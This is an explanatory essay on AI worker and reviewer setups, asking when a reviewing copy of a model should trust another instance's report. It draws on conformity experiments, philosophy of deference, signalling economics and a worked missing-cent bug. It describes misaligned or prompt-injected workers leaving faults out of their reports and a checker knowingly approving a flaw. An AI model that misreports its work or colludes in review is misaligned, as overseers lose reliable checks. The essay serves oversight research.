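# When a Reviewing Copy Trusts a Misleading Worker Model

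## What happens when one copy of a model checks another's work?

Companies that give long tasks to large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often split the work. One running instance of a model does the task, such as changing a piece of software. Another instance, often of the same model, reviews the result and decides whether to accept it. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a team of reviewing agents checks nearly every change to the company's code, according to its announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

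The instance that did the work also writes a report on it, and the checking instance usually reads that report. If the report is wrong and the checker relies on it, bad work passes with the approval of both instances.

### Weights, context and the hand-over

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one use to the next. Its answers also depend on its context, which is the text the model is currently working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of any program it has run. An instance is one set of weights running on one context. A company can start a thousand instances from the same weights, and none will have any record of what the others did unless a person or a program writes it into their contexts.

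In larger systems a lead instance, the orchestrator, splits up a job and hands out the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one for web research. The lead agent gives each subordinate agent an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Anthropic's engineers settled on this after shorter briefs had failed. When the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one agent went off to the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. (In the configuration that Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the others on Claude Sonnet 4, so these were relatives and not copies.)

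A parent agent and its subagent exchange little information. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build such systems on Claude, a subagent normally starts without any of its parent's conversation. It gets its own standing instructions, a prompt that the parent writes, the project's shared notes and a set of tools, but not the parent's instructions or tool results. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, not what the subagent read or ran along the way. Developers can set the subagent to run on the parent's model, in which case the two agents are copies of the same model.

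The *worker* is the instance that does the task and reports on it. It returns an output and an *account*, which is what it tells others about that output. In programming, the output is a set of changed lines and the account is the separate message that accompanies them. The two overlap in research, where a summary of forty web pages is both the product and a claim about what the pages contain. The *checker* is any instance that decides whether to accept the output, either the orchestrator or a separate reviewer. A *reviewing copy* is a checker that runs on the same weights as the worker.

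A reviewer has a *fresh context* if it starts a new session and sees none of the worker's earlier conversation. Anthropic's system also offers a "fork", which copies the conversation so far. A reviewer that begins as a fork of the worker starts with the worker's conclusions as well as everything the worker read.

### The same habits without the same evidence

A reviewing copy tends to give the same answers as the worker, though not always, because language models pick their words partly at random. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six current models to fill the blank in ten sentences, a hundred times per sentence. In more than half of the sixty model-sentence pairs, no word besides the most common one came up five or more times, so asking the same model again would mostly have produced the same word.

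*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports a similar tendency in writing software, a very different task from filling in a blank. The author, a developer who blogs as paddo, has models redo past changes from a real code base and grades them with the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This is weak evidence, because it comes from four runs on one change and concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. Reviewers can sometimes spot mistakes they would have made themselves. Still, a copy that overlooks a case when writing code is unlikely to catch the omission when reviewing it.

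The checking copy lacks the worker's evidence. If the worker ran some tests, its context contains the command, the results, and perhaps a warning that it chose to ignore. The checker's context may contain only the statement that the tests pass. Because the two have identical weights, the checker may have a fair idea of what the worker can do, but those weights hold no record of what the worker did on this task.

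The example code reviewer in Anthropic's guide can open files, search their text and find them by name, but it cannot run anything. A separate agent can run tests. The reviewer can read a test and judge whether it is sensible, but it has to rely on someone else to tell it whether the test passes.

### A missing cent

Suppose an online shop lets customers pay in three monthly instalments. For an order of $100.00, the code divides by three, rounds to the nearest cent and charges $33.33 a month. That adds up to $99.99, so the shop loses a cent on every such order. A worker is asked to fix this rounding error. It changes the code so that the last instalment covers the difference ($33.33, $33.33 and $33.34) and reports that the change is tested and complete. The checker, a reviewing copy with a fresh context, receives the changed lines and the report.

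The repair itself is correct, but the shop's refund routine calculates the instalments separately, in the old way, and pays back three times $33.33. A customer who cancels after paying $100.00 gets back $99.99. The change is incomplete, and if the checker approves it, that is a *false acceptance*, the approval of output that is wrong. This can happen in several ways.

Perhaps the refund routine belongs to another team and sits in a code repository that the checker cannot open. Neither the changed lines nor the report contains any hint of it. The fault lies outside the change, so the checker will not find it however carefully it reviews the changed lines.

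Or suppose the refund routine is in the next file, where a search for "instalment" would find it immediately. The checker doesn't search, because the worker has reported the change as tested and complete. This is *deference*, which means relying on the worker's account or standing to accept output the checker hasn't verified.

The checker may instead open the file, work out that refunds will now fall a cent short, and approve the change anyway. Deliberately approving a fault it has recognised is called *complicity*.

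All three cases end with the same approved change and the same missing cent, but they call for different remedies. Wider access to the code would help a checker that could not see the refund routine, but not one that could have opened the file and didn't. Removing the worker's report might make a deferring checker look harder, but it wouldn't help a checker that can't open the code. Neither measure would do much about a complicit checker, because it already knows about the error.

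In real cases, deference and missing information can overlap. A checker that cannot run the tests and accepts the worker's claim that they pass is deferring by the definition above, but it also cannot see the test results. One way to separate the two causes is to give the same checker the same change without the worker's report. If it then looks for the refund routine and finds it, the report caused the earlier failure. If it still approves the change, the cause is what it could see or what it could understand. A checker may see the faulty lines without recognizing the fault. That possibility deserves some weight when the checker is a copy of the worker, because the worker also failed to recognize the fault.

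Deferring to the worker can be reasonable, because a checker that took nothing on trust would have to redo most of the job. If the worker had found and corrected the refund routine, the checker's trust would have saved time and done no harm.

Reviewers do miss faults of this kind. In one example from paddo, code counted a refund twice after a timeout at Stripe, a payment processor. He reports that Claude's review had passed the change and that two models from other companies then each found the bug independently. He cautions that in some of his cases new code had arrived between the reviews, so Claude may not have seen all the code that contained the bugs. It is also unclear from such a miss whether the reviewer lacked information, misunderstood the code or trusted the author too much.

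### Why an account may be wrong

A worker model can give a false report without lying. In the example, it may have run the instalment tests, got passing results and overlooked refunds, which would make "tested and complete" an honest overstatement.

Worse, the worker might be *misaligned*, meaning that it has aims of its own that conflict with its task. It might then know about the refund routine and leave it out of the report. Or the worker might be *compromised*, meaning that an outsider has turned it against its task, for instance by placing instructions for the agent in the bug ticket that describes the rounding error. The report could have the same wording in all these cases, so a checker that relies on the report can't tell them apart.

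A reviewing copy may offer some protection against a worker compromised by an outsider's text, because that text is in the worker's context and a reviewer with a fresh context starts without it. It may offer very little protection against a misaligned worker, because bad aims that come from training are in the weights, and the copy may well have them too.

### From Asch's students to language models

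The worry that a checker will go along with a wrong statement has roots in research on people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment on group pressure that Solomon Asch first reported in 1951. Seven to nine male students sat in a room and announced in turn which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one of them were working for the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave the same wrong answer. People ordinarily make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects accepted the group's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices.

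Asch's basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. But the result is easy to overstate. About a quarter of Asch's subjects never gave in, and most answers were correct. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how social psychologists present their classic studies, objects that they tend to leave out this half of the finding.

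Asch's subjects erred 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% when two did, and 31.8% when three did. Larger groups added little. A lone worker reporting to a lone checker resembles the one-person condition, in which subjects erred least. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded most said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others said they had gone along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. The same wrong answer could therefore come from a changed belief or from a wish to be agreeable.

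Language models also give way to others, as researchers first found with users. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, trace this finding to two 2023 papers, by Sharma and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues, in which models yield to a human's authority even when their own answer is correct. This is usually called sycophancy. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, then adapted Asch's set-up to groups of models. The model under test answers last, after six other agents have all given the same answer. All the models they evaluated showed some *conformity*, meaning they gave up their own answer for the other agents' answer.

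Newer models show the same tendency. Hussain and Nielbo observed it in 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, and a single wrong peer was enough to produce it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou observed it in all six of the current models they tested, though these almost never moved towards a word whose meaning was far from their own choice. A fill-in-the-blank test can't show whether this carries over to code review, but if it does, a misleading report is riskier when it is close to the reviewer's own conclusion.

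Unlike a model reviewing another's work, Asch's students could compare the group's answer with the lines in front of them. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, going along to fit in, from informational influence, taking others' answers as evidence about something uncertain. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use these terms to label their test conditions but don't claim that a model feels social pressure. In the payment example, the influence is almost entirely informational. The worker has seen test results and the checker has not, so the checker has no answer of its own on that point to give up.

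## When should a checker believe the worker's account?

The best reason to believe the worker is that it has evidence the checker lacks, such as its test results. Philosophers have asked when a person should adopt the opinion of someone better informed, including their own future self. A future self is a closer match for a copy of a model than any human colleague would be.

### Trusting a better-informed self

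In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued for the reflection principle, a rule for people who know something about their own future opinions. Someone who learns that tomorrow she will put the chance of rain at 25% should put it at 25% today. With H for any claim, x for any probability and the upright bar for "given that", the rule is:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = x) = x

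*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) applies the same idea to other people. Elga treats his local weather forecaster as an "expert", which means that given her probability for rain is 60%, his is also 60%. He defers to her information, because she has everything he has and more, and to her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from that information. If he saw that she was drunk, he would have to stop deferring to her judgement, however much she knew about the weather.

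In the simplest case, a worker and a checker share their priors, the probabilities they start from before they see any evidence. Suppose the worker has seen everything the checker has seen, plus a set of test results. Many different sets of results could have left the worker 90% sure that its change is sound. According to the shared priors, the change is sound in 90% of those cases overall. So a checker that learns only that the worker is 90% sure should be 90% sure too, because any other figure would contradict its own priors.

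Elga declines to say how far one should trust the judgement of a given adviser, since the answer differs for weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbours. For a reviewing copy, part of the answer is available in advance. The worker runs on the same weights, so the checker has no general reason to think that the worker handles evidence worse than it would itself, and the worker has more evidence. This is the argument from shared priors, and for ordinary work by an honest worker it is a good one. (The match is looser than in the philosophers' examples. A model's weights are not literally a list of probabilities, and two copies with different instructions may weigh the same evidence differently.)

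The checker may also know things that the worker doesn't. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds for rain and that his forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't copy her figure, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. An adviser whom one treats this way is a "guru" in Elga's terms. If P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X for the extra information, the rule becomes:

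P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

In the payment example, the orchestrator might have learned from the shop's owner that customers often cancel after paying in full, while the worker's instructions cover only the rounding error. The worker may be 95% sure that its fix is complete, but the orchestrator should estimate how sure the worker would have been if it had known about the cancellations. A copy is well placed to do this because it can put the same question to itself.

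A better-informed self can still have impaired judgement. Elga discusses Bob, who expects that by midnight he will be drunk and certain that he can drive, and who is right to disregard that future opinion. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics of his principle, likens most of their examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general, which would exclude such cases.

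A compromised worker is such a case, because an outsider's text has changed what it does. Under Elga's own rule, how much to trust a past or future self depends on how much the two selves agree on related matters. Trust is therefore high across ordinary changes of mind and low across an abrupt one, such as a religious conversion. A checker that sees only the final report can't tell whether the worker has changed that abruptly.

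Sometimes the checker has looked into the question itself and reached the opposite conclusion. Elga advises people who disagree to set aside their reasoning about the disputed point and ask who would probably be right in a disagreement of this sort. If two equally good judges disagree about a horse race they both watched, each should think they have a 50% chance of being right, however sure they feel. He argues that if each could reasonably favour their own verdict, one could conclude from a long run of disagreements alone that the other had made most of the mistakes, which is absurd. Two copies that have read the same lines are almost equally good judges, but the circumstances of the disagreement also matter. If the checker has opened the refund file and the report gives no sign that the worker did, the checker should keep its view that the fix is incomplete.

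The argument from shared priors doesn't show that the shared judgement is good. A checker that defers to a copy gets roughly the opinion it would have formed from the worker's evidence, including any mistake both would make. Elga mentions the fallacy of "bootstrapping", in which a person confirms that her eyesight is reliable by using that same eyesight to check what she sees. Treating agreement between two copies as proof that the model is reliable is close to this fallacy.

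### From the worker's belief to its report

Elga's formulas start from what the adviser believes, but a checker has only what the worker wrote. To infer the worker's belief from its report, the checker has to assume that the report states that belief and that the worker shares the checker's aims. When a worker is misleading, at least one of these assumptions is false.

If the worker knows about the refund routine but still writes "tested and complete", the checker can no longer tell from the report what the worker believes. The only reason to trust the worker was that it had better information, and the checker can't benefit from that information now.

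A worker's aims affect how far a checker can rely on its report, even when every sentence in it is sincere. A worker that aims to close the task can list the tests that pass and leave out a question it never investigated. Calling a change "ready to merge" into the main code is also partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so it is a good guide only for a checker with the same aims as the worker.

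Identical weights only weakly support either assumption, because a compromised worker has them too. If the weights carry bad aims, the worker and the reviewing copy may have the same aims. The copy might then have good reason to believe the worker, but the company relying on both would not.

### What the word "checked" is worth

A checker rarely knows whether a particular worker is misleading. At best it has an estimate of how common such workers are. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this rate matters.

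Suppose workers, all of them honest, hand in 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective. They write "checked" on 95% of the sound changes and, because their checks miss some faults, on 20% of the defective ones. The word appears on 855 sound changes and 20 defective ones. Of these 875 changes, 2.3% are defective, compared with 10% of all changes, so the checker has good reason to take the word seriously.

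Now suppose misleading workers produce 5% of the changes. They write "checked" on every change they make, and half of those changes are defective. Honest workers produce the other 95% and behave as before.

| Out of 1,000 changes | All workers honest | 5% of changes from misleading workers |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 100 | 120 |
| Changes with "checked" | 875 | 881 |
| Defective changes with "checked" | 20 | 44 |
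| Share defective, with "checked" | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Share defective, without "checked" | 64% | 64% |

The defect rate among the "checked" changes rises from 2.3% to 5.0%. Misleading workers produced one change in twenty but 25 of the 44 defects, or about 57%.

The checker can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the word "checked" should shift the odds that a change is sound. An honest worker writes "checked" on 95% of sound changes and 20% of defective ones, so the word is 4.75 times as likely on a sound change. For an honest worker's change, the checker should put the odds at 9 to 1 before reading the word and nearly 43 to 1 after. A misleading worker writes "checked" on everything, so the word should not shift the odds when it comes from that worker.

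Changes without the word "checked" are as likely to be defective as before, because misleading workers always include it. The defect rate for these changes is 64% in both groups.

Whether 5.0% is too high depends on how much a thorough check costs compared with a missed defect. If a thorough check finds every defect, then checking every "checked" change is worthwhile when a missed defect costs more than about 44 times as much as a check with only honest workers, or about 20 times as much with the misleading workers included. A deliberate defect may also do more harm than an accidental one. If each of the misleading workers' defects costs ten times as much as an honest mistake, the expected loss per "checked" change is about thirteen times what it is when every worker is honest.

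If an outsider's text has compromised the workers, 5% can be the share of them that are misleading, since the text may reach only some of them. But copies share weights, so if the bad aims are in the weights, 5% has to be the chance that every worker is misleading (assuming that they all act on those aims). The expected number of defects among the "checked" changes is still 44, but it now averages a 95% chance of 20 defects and a 5% chance of 500.

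### Why a free assertion is worth little

It costs a worker nothing to write "checked". Economists call such statements cheap talk, and the standard model of it comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The model is about equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

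An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the precision gets lost. The worker knows the quality of its change on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The checker wants to give the change a score equal to its quality, and the worker wants a score 0.1 higher. If the checker believed the exact figures the worker reported, the worker would add 0.1 to them. A checker that expected this would subtract 0.1, the worker would then add more, and before long the figures would mean nothing.

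The checker can still believe a coarser report. Suppose the worker reports only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the checker responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A worker whose change is worth 0.2 would like a score of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it does best to report "below 0.3" truthfully. A worker whose change is worth 0.5 would like 0.6, which is closer to 0.65, so it does best to report "above 0.3", also truthfully. But if workers wanted scores 0.25 higher than their changes were worth, no dividing line would work, and their reports would carry no information.

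Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A worker at the other extreme tries to get every change accepted, whatever its quality. The misleading workers in the earlier calculation behave this way, so their reports of "checked" gave the checker no information.

The model assumes a receiver who knows how far the sender's interests differ from his own and allows for the difference. A checker that wrongly assumes the worker shares its interests makes no such allowance, so a false report can do more damage than it would in equilibrium.

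In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people passed on less information when their interests diverged from the receiver's, as expected, but consistently more than the theory predicts. Language models may also be more forthcoming than the theory predicts, since developers try to train them to be honest. That would be a reason to give a worker's word some weight even when its aims are in doubt, though how much is an empirical question.

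### Claims that someone can check

The outcome is very different if the sender can't get away with lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this second branch of the theory to two 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which the sender can withhold information but not falsify it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that may hold anything from zero to 100 apples. Customers can count the apples after the sale, so the label has to be true, though it can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the customer concludes that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this does best to state the exact number.

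Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about any data the salesman withholds, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

These results apply only to claims that are specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't detailed enough to verify. "Tested and complete" is more like the doctor's claim. A worker could instead write that it searched the code for "instalment", found the word in four files, and ran 37 tests, all of which passed. A checker with a search tool can repeat the search. If it can't run code, it can ask for the record of the test run or hand the tests to an agent that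 can run them.

Someone also has to check the worker's claims at least some of the time, and the worker has to face a penalty for false ones. Grossman's diamond seller, for example, gives a written guarantee that the customer can return an underweight stone. If nobody ever reruns the 37 tests, the worker risks no more by falsely claiming that they passed than by writing "checked".

The apple box example also suggests how to read an omission. Suppose the worker's report lists its tests but doesn't mention whether any other part of the code calculates instalments. A worker that had searched and found nothing could have said so in one line. The omission suggests that the worker either didn't search or found something it preferred not to mention. In both cases, the checker should run the search itself.

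But Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and a checker often can't. An honest worker that never considered refunds submits the same report as a misleading worker that found the refund routine and left it out. Milgrom recognises this limitation and suggests a model in which the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has, but he doesn't pursue it. For a checker, then, silence is revealing on points that any careful worker would have covered, but much less so on matters the worker may never have come across.

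Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A checker that reads a short summary of a long job is in a similar position. If the worker made forty observations and reports five, a checker that doubts the worker's aims shouldn't treat those five as typical.

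### Confidence and reputation

When people can't check a claim, they often go by how sure the speaker seems. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other's were overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were.

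A confident speaker can lose this advantage by turning out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that a mistake damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment in which participants judged two witnesses to a car accident. They at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

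MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. Price and Stone's students didn't make this correction, possibly because overconfidence is harder to spot in a series of percentages than in a plain mistake. But according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

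It is reasonable to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy as long as it usually is one. But a checker that starts with a fresh context knows of no past mistakes by the worker. Other instances of the worker's model may have been confidently wrong ten times this week, and the checker can't know this unless someone has put it into the checker's context. Language models may respond to confident wording more or less strongly than people do, but even an ideally rational checker would lack the information it needs to discount the worker's confidence.

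A bad reputation would hurt people's later dealings, which also deters them from making false claims. An instance that ends with its task has no later dealings to protect. Grossman considers a seller with no lasting relationship to the buyer or to anyone the buyer talks to, because such a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead. He finds that verification can take the place of reputation. If buyers can't verify quality itself, a warranty can serve instead, provided it covers something they can observe, such as whether a car breaks down.

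For a worker instance, the closest equivalent to a warranty might be a later test that automatically reverses the worker's change if the change fails. This would deter a worker that wants its change to last, but not one that achieves its purpose before the test runs.

A model can have a reputation even if a single instance of it can't. For each kind of task, a company can record how often a particular model's claim of "tested and complete" turned out to be true, and give the checker the figures. The 95% and 20% in the earlier calculation are figures of this kind, and someone would have to measure them. They help the checker judge the risk of honest mistakes and of habits that all copies share, but they help much less with a worker compromised by a bug ticket it read that morning.

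### The cost of believing nothing

A checker could avoid being misled by ignoring every account. Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) explain in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people don't do this because they depend heavily on what others tell them, even though this exposes them to honest errors and deceit. For communication to remain worthwhile, they argue, people need ways to assess both the speaker and the message, for instance by comparing the message with what they already believe. They call this vigilance, and consider it compatible with trust but not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust one another not to collide because everyone is paying some attention.

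In the invented numbers for the group with misleading workers, a checker that ignored the workers' accounts would face 1,000 changes containing 120 defects, with no idea where to start. If it reads the reports, it can start with the 119 changes whose reports lack the word "checked", which are about 12% of the changes but contain 76 of the 120 defects. It can then use any remaining time on the other changes, beginning with those where a defect would do the most harm.

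A checker should believe some statements even from a worker whose aims are in doubt. If the worker reports that it didn't look at refunds, the checker should believe this and look at them, because a worker that only wanted its change accepted would have had little reason to mention the omission.

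## How often do models give up a right answer for a colleague's wrong one?

Researchers mostly use quiz questions to study how readily language models defer to one another, because quizzes have answer keys. A model answers a question alone, then answers it again after learning that other models chose a different answer. A quiz is very different from a code review, but it isolates a step that matters in both, where a model that would have been right defers to one that is wrong.

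### One wrong peer, then four

Hussain and Nielbo collected more than a million graded answers in this way. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 14 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The questions came from three standard tests. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law, GPQA has 427 multiple-choice questions on difficult science, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions without answer options.

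Each model first answered the questions alone. It was then shown the ones it had got right a second time, with a note that other AI assistants had answered them. The researchers invented these assistants and wrote lines for them that gave a wrong answer, such as "I believe it is A." On the multiple-choice tests, nearly all the models had to reply with a single letter and had no room to write out their reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models swapped for the peers' wrong one, averaged over the 23 models.

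| What the peers answered | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four, all giving the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

The averages hide very large differences. Against four wrong peers on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat swapped 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat swapped 83.7%.

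When models abandoned a right answer, they switched to the option the four peers had named about 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% on GPQA. If the longer prompt had merely unsettled them, their new answers should have spread over the three wrong options, and only about a third would have matched the peers' choice. On SimpleQA, where a model could have written anything, 88% of the new answers reproduced the peers' answer exactly.

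Some of the answers that models gave up were lucky guesses. Guessing on a four-option question gives the right answer a quarter of the time. The average score on GPQA was 36.9%, which is what a model would get if it could reliably answer about 16% of the questions and guessed on the rest. In that case, 57% of its correct answers would be guesses, and it would have no basis for keeping them. On MMLU, the corresponding share is about 12%.

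To allow for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at the answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four unanimous peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. This filter is strict, since it removes every answer that gave way to one peer, including those the model knew. For the same reason, it can't correct the one-peer figures, so an unknown part of the 11.2% and the 36.5% consists of guesses. Blind guesses are rarely right on SimpleQA, so they can't explain much of the 42.5%.

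### What a model can check for itself

Among these 23 models, the bigger ones were no better at keeping their correct answers. The correlation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses for each word was close to zero on MMLU (+0.01) and not significant on the other two tests. Accuracy predicted conformity better than size did, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Models that could answer more questions alone gave up fewer of their correct answers.

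The link between accuracy and conformity is much stronger across subjects than across models. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, conformity fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.92. On GPQA, four wrong peers overturned 62.5% of correct answers in chemistry but 39.5% in biology. On SimpleQA, they overturned 77.5% of the answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that were people's names.

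Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model gives in to its peers when it has no way to check its answer. It can check an algebra answer by working through the problem. When a question asks for the year of a treaty, the model has only the date it recalls and the one its peers gave, and recalling other dates doesn't help it check this one. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice tests, still gave up 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

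This explanation fits the figures, but accuracy only roughly measures a model's ability to check an answer. Subjects with low accuracy also contain more lucky guesses, which would produce some of the same pattern. The link between a model's accuracy and its conformity still holds after filtering for guesses, at −0.62 on MMLU and −0.40 on GPQA. Reasoning before answering made models better at judging their peers only on subjects where they could derive the answer, which supports the explanation more directly.

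An earlier benchmark seemed to show that larger models do keep more of their right answers. Weng and colleagues built BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of them requiring several steps of reasoning, and tested 11 models alongside six peers who all gave wrong answers. GPT-4o got 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong. Qwen2 lost 95.3% of its correct answers with 7 billion parameters and 28.9% with 72 billion. A smaller version of Llama 3 lost 61.1%, and a larger one lost 14.7%.

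The two results are compatible if size matters mainly through accuracy. Within one family, the larger model is usually better. Hussain and Nielbo's models came from 19 families and all had at least 14 billion parameters, so a large model in their pool was often just older or less efficient.

BenchForm also tests models with peers that give right answers for several rounds before giving a wrong one. An orchestrator is in a similar position when it has already accepted good work from the same worker. Across the largest models from five series, the average share of correct answers lost rose from 23.5% to 31.3%. It rose from 24.4% to 37.9% for GPT-4o but fell from 39.7% to 28.4% for Gemma 2, so a good record doesn't increase every model's trust.

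### Misleading and correcting

A colleague can also be right when the model is wrong, and then giving way improves the model's answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared switches from right to wrong with switches from wrong to right in four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 questions, read the answers of six scripted peers and answered again, with its first answer still in view.

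As a baseline, Qu and colleagues used a divided group of six peers, in which three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers with this group and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, an increase of 47 percentage points. Helpful changes increased by only 19 points, with models correcting 32.7% of their wrong answers with the divided group and 51.5% when all six peers were right.

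Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The peers in their study gave answers without any explanation, which may make a model doubt itself without helping it solve a problem it has failed. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder than the ones it gets right.

The choice of baseline probably widens the gap too. In the divided group, the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer had one, which would already reduce harmful changes and increase helpful ones in the baseline. Comparing only the unanimous groups gives 62.9% and 51.5%, a much smaller difference.

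Not all four models follow the pattern. Against unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it almost always went along with the group. Gemma-2-9B barely moved in either direction. Mistral-7B showed the opposite asymmetry, since peer agreement added 15.5 points to its helpful changes and 9.6 to its harmful ones.

Hussain and Nielbo, by contrast, found that models were easier to correct than to mislead. When four peers asserted the right answer, models corrected about 59% of their wrong answers on MMLU. When four peers asserted a wrong one, models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers. On SimpleQA the figures were about 95% and 71%. Hussain and Nielbo used larger models than Qu and colleagues, and different questions, but their results show that models aren't always easier to mislead than to correct.

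Models that start with a wrong answer can also switch to a different wrong answer. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the wrong answer that all six peers shared. A checker's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the checker read the worker's conclusion first, even when it would have got the answer wrong anyway.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the peers

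In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, all six peers said only that they weren't sure, and the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Models sometimes change an answer just because they have to give it again, so a study that attributes every change to the peers will overstate the peers' influence.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and picked out 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these questions again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer. In one run it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. None of the peers' answers were scripted.

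This gave 5,200 cases, which Hao and colleagues sorted by what it took to change the answer. If a copy changed its answer with no peers present, they counted the case as instability. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning, they counted it as conformity. If it kept its answer in both of those runs and adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning, they counted it as persuasion by reasons.

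| Source of the change | Cases | Share of all cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Persuasion by reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases (32.4%) the answer never changed, and the remaining 143 fit none of these patterns.

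Without the no-peer run, conformity would have looked far more common. Copies changed their answer in 2,436 cases after seeing the peers' answers, but in 55% of those cases they also changed it when alone. Only 960 of the 2,436 cases, or 39%, met the test for conformity. The test may be too strict, because peers can still influence which new answer a copy picks, even if it would have changed its answer anyway. Copies conformed in 29.3% of the 3,277 cases where their answer was stable without peers.

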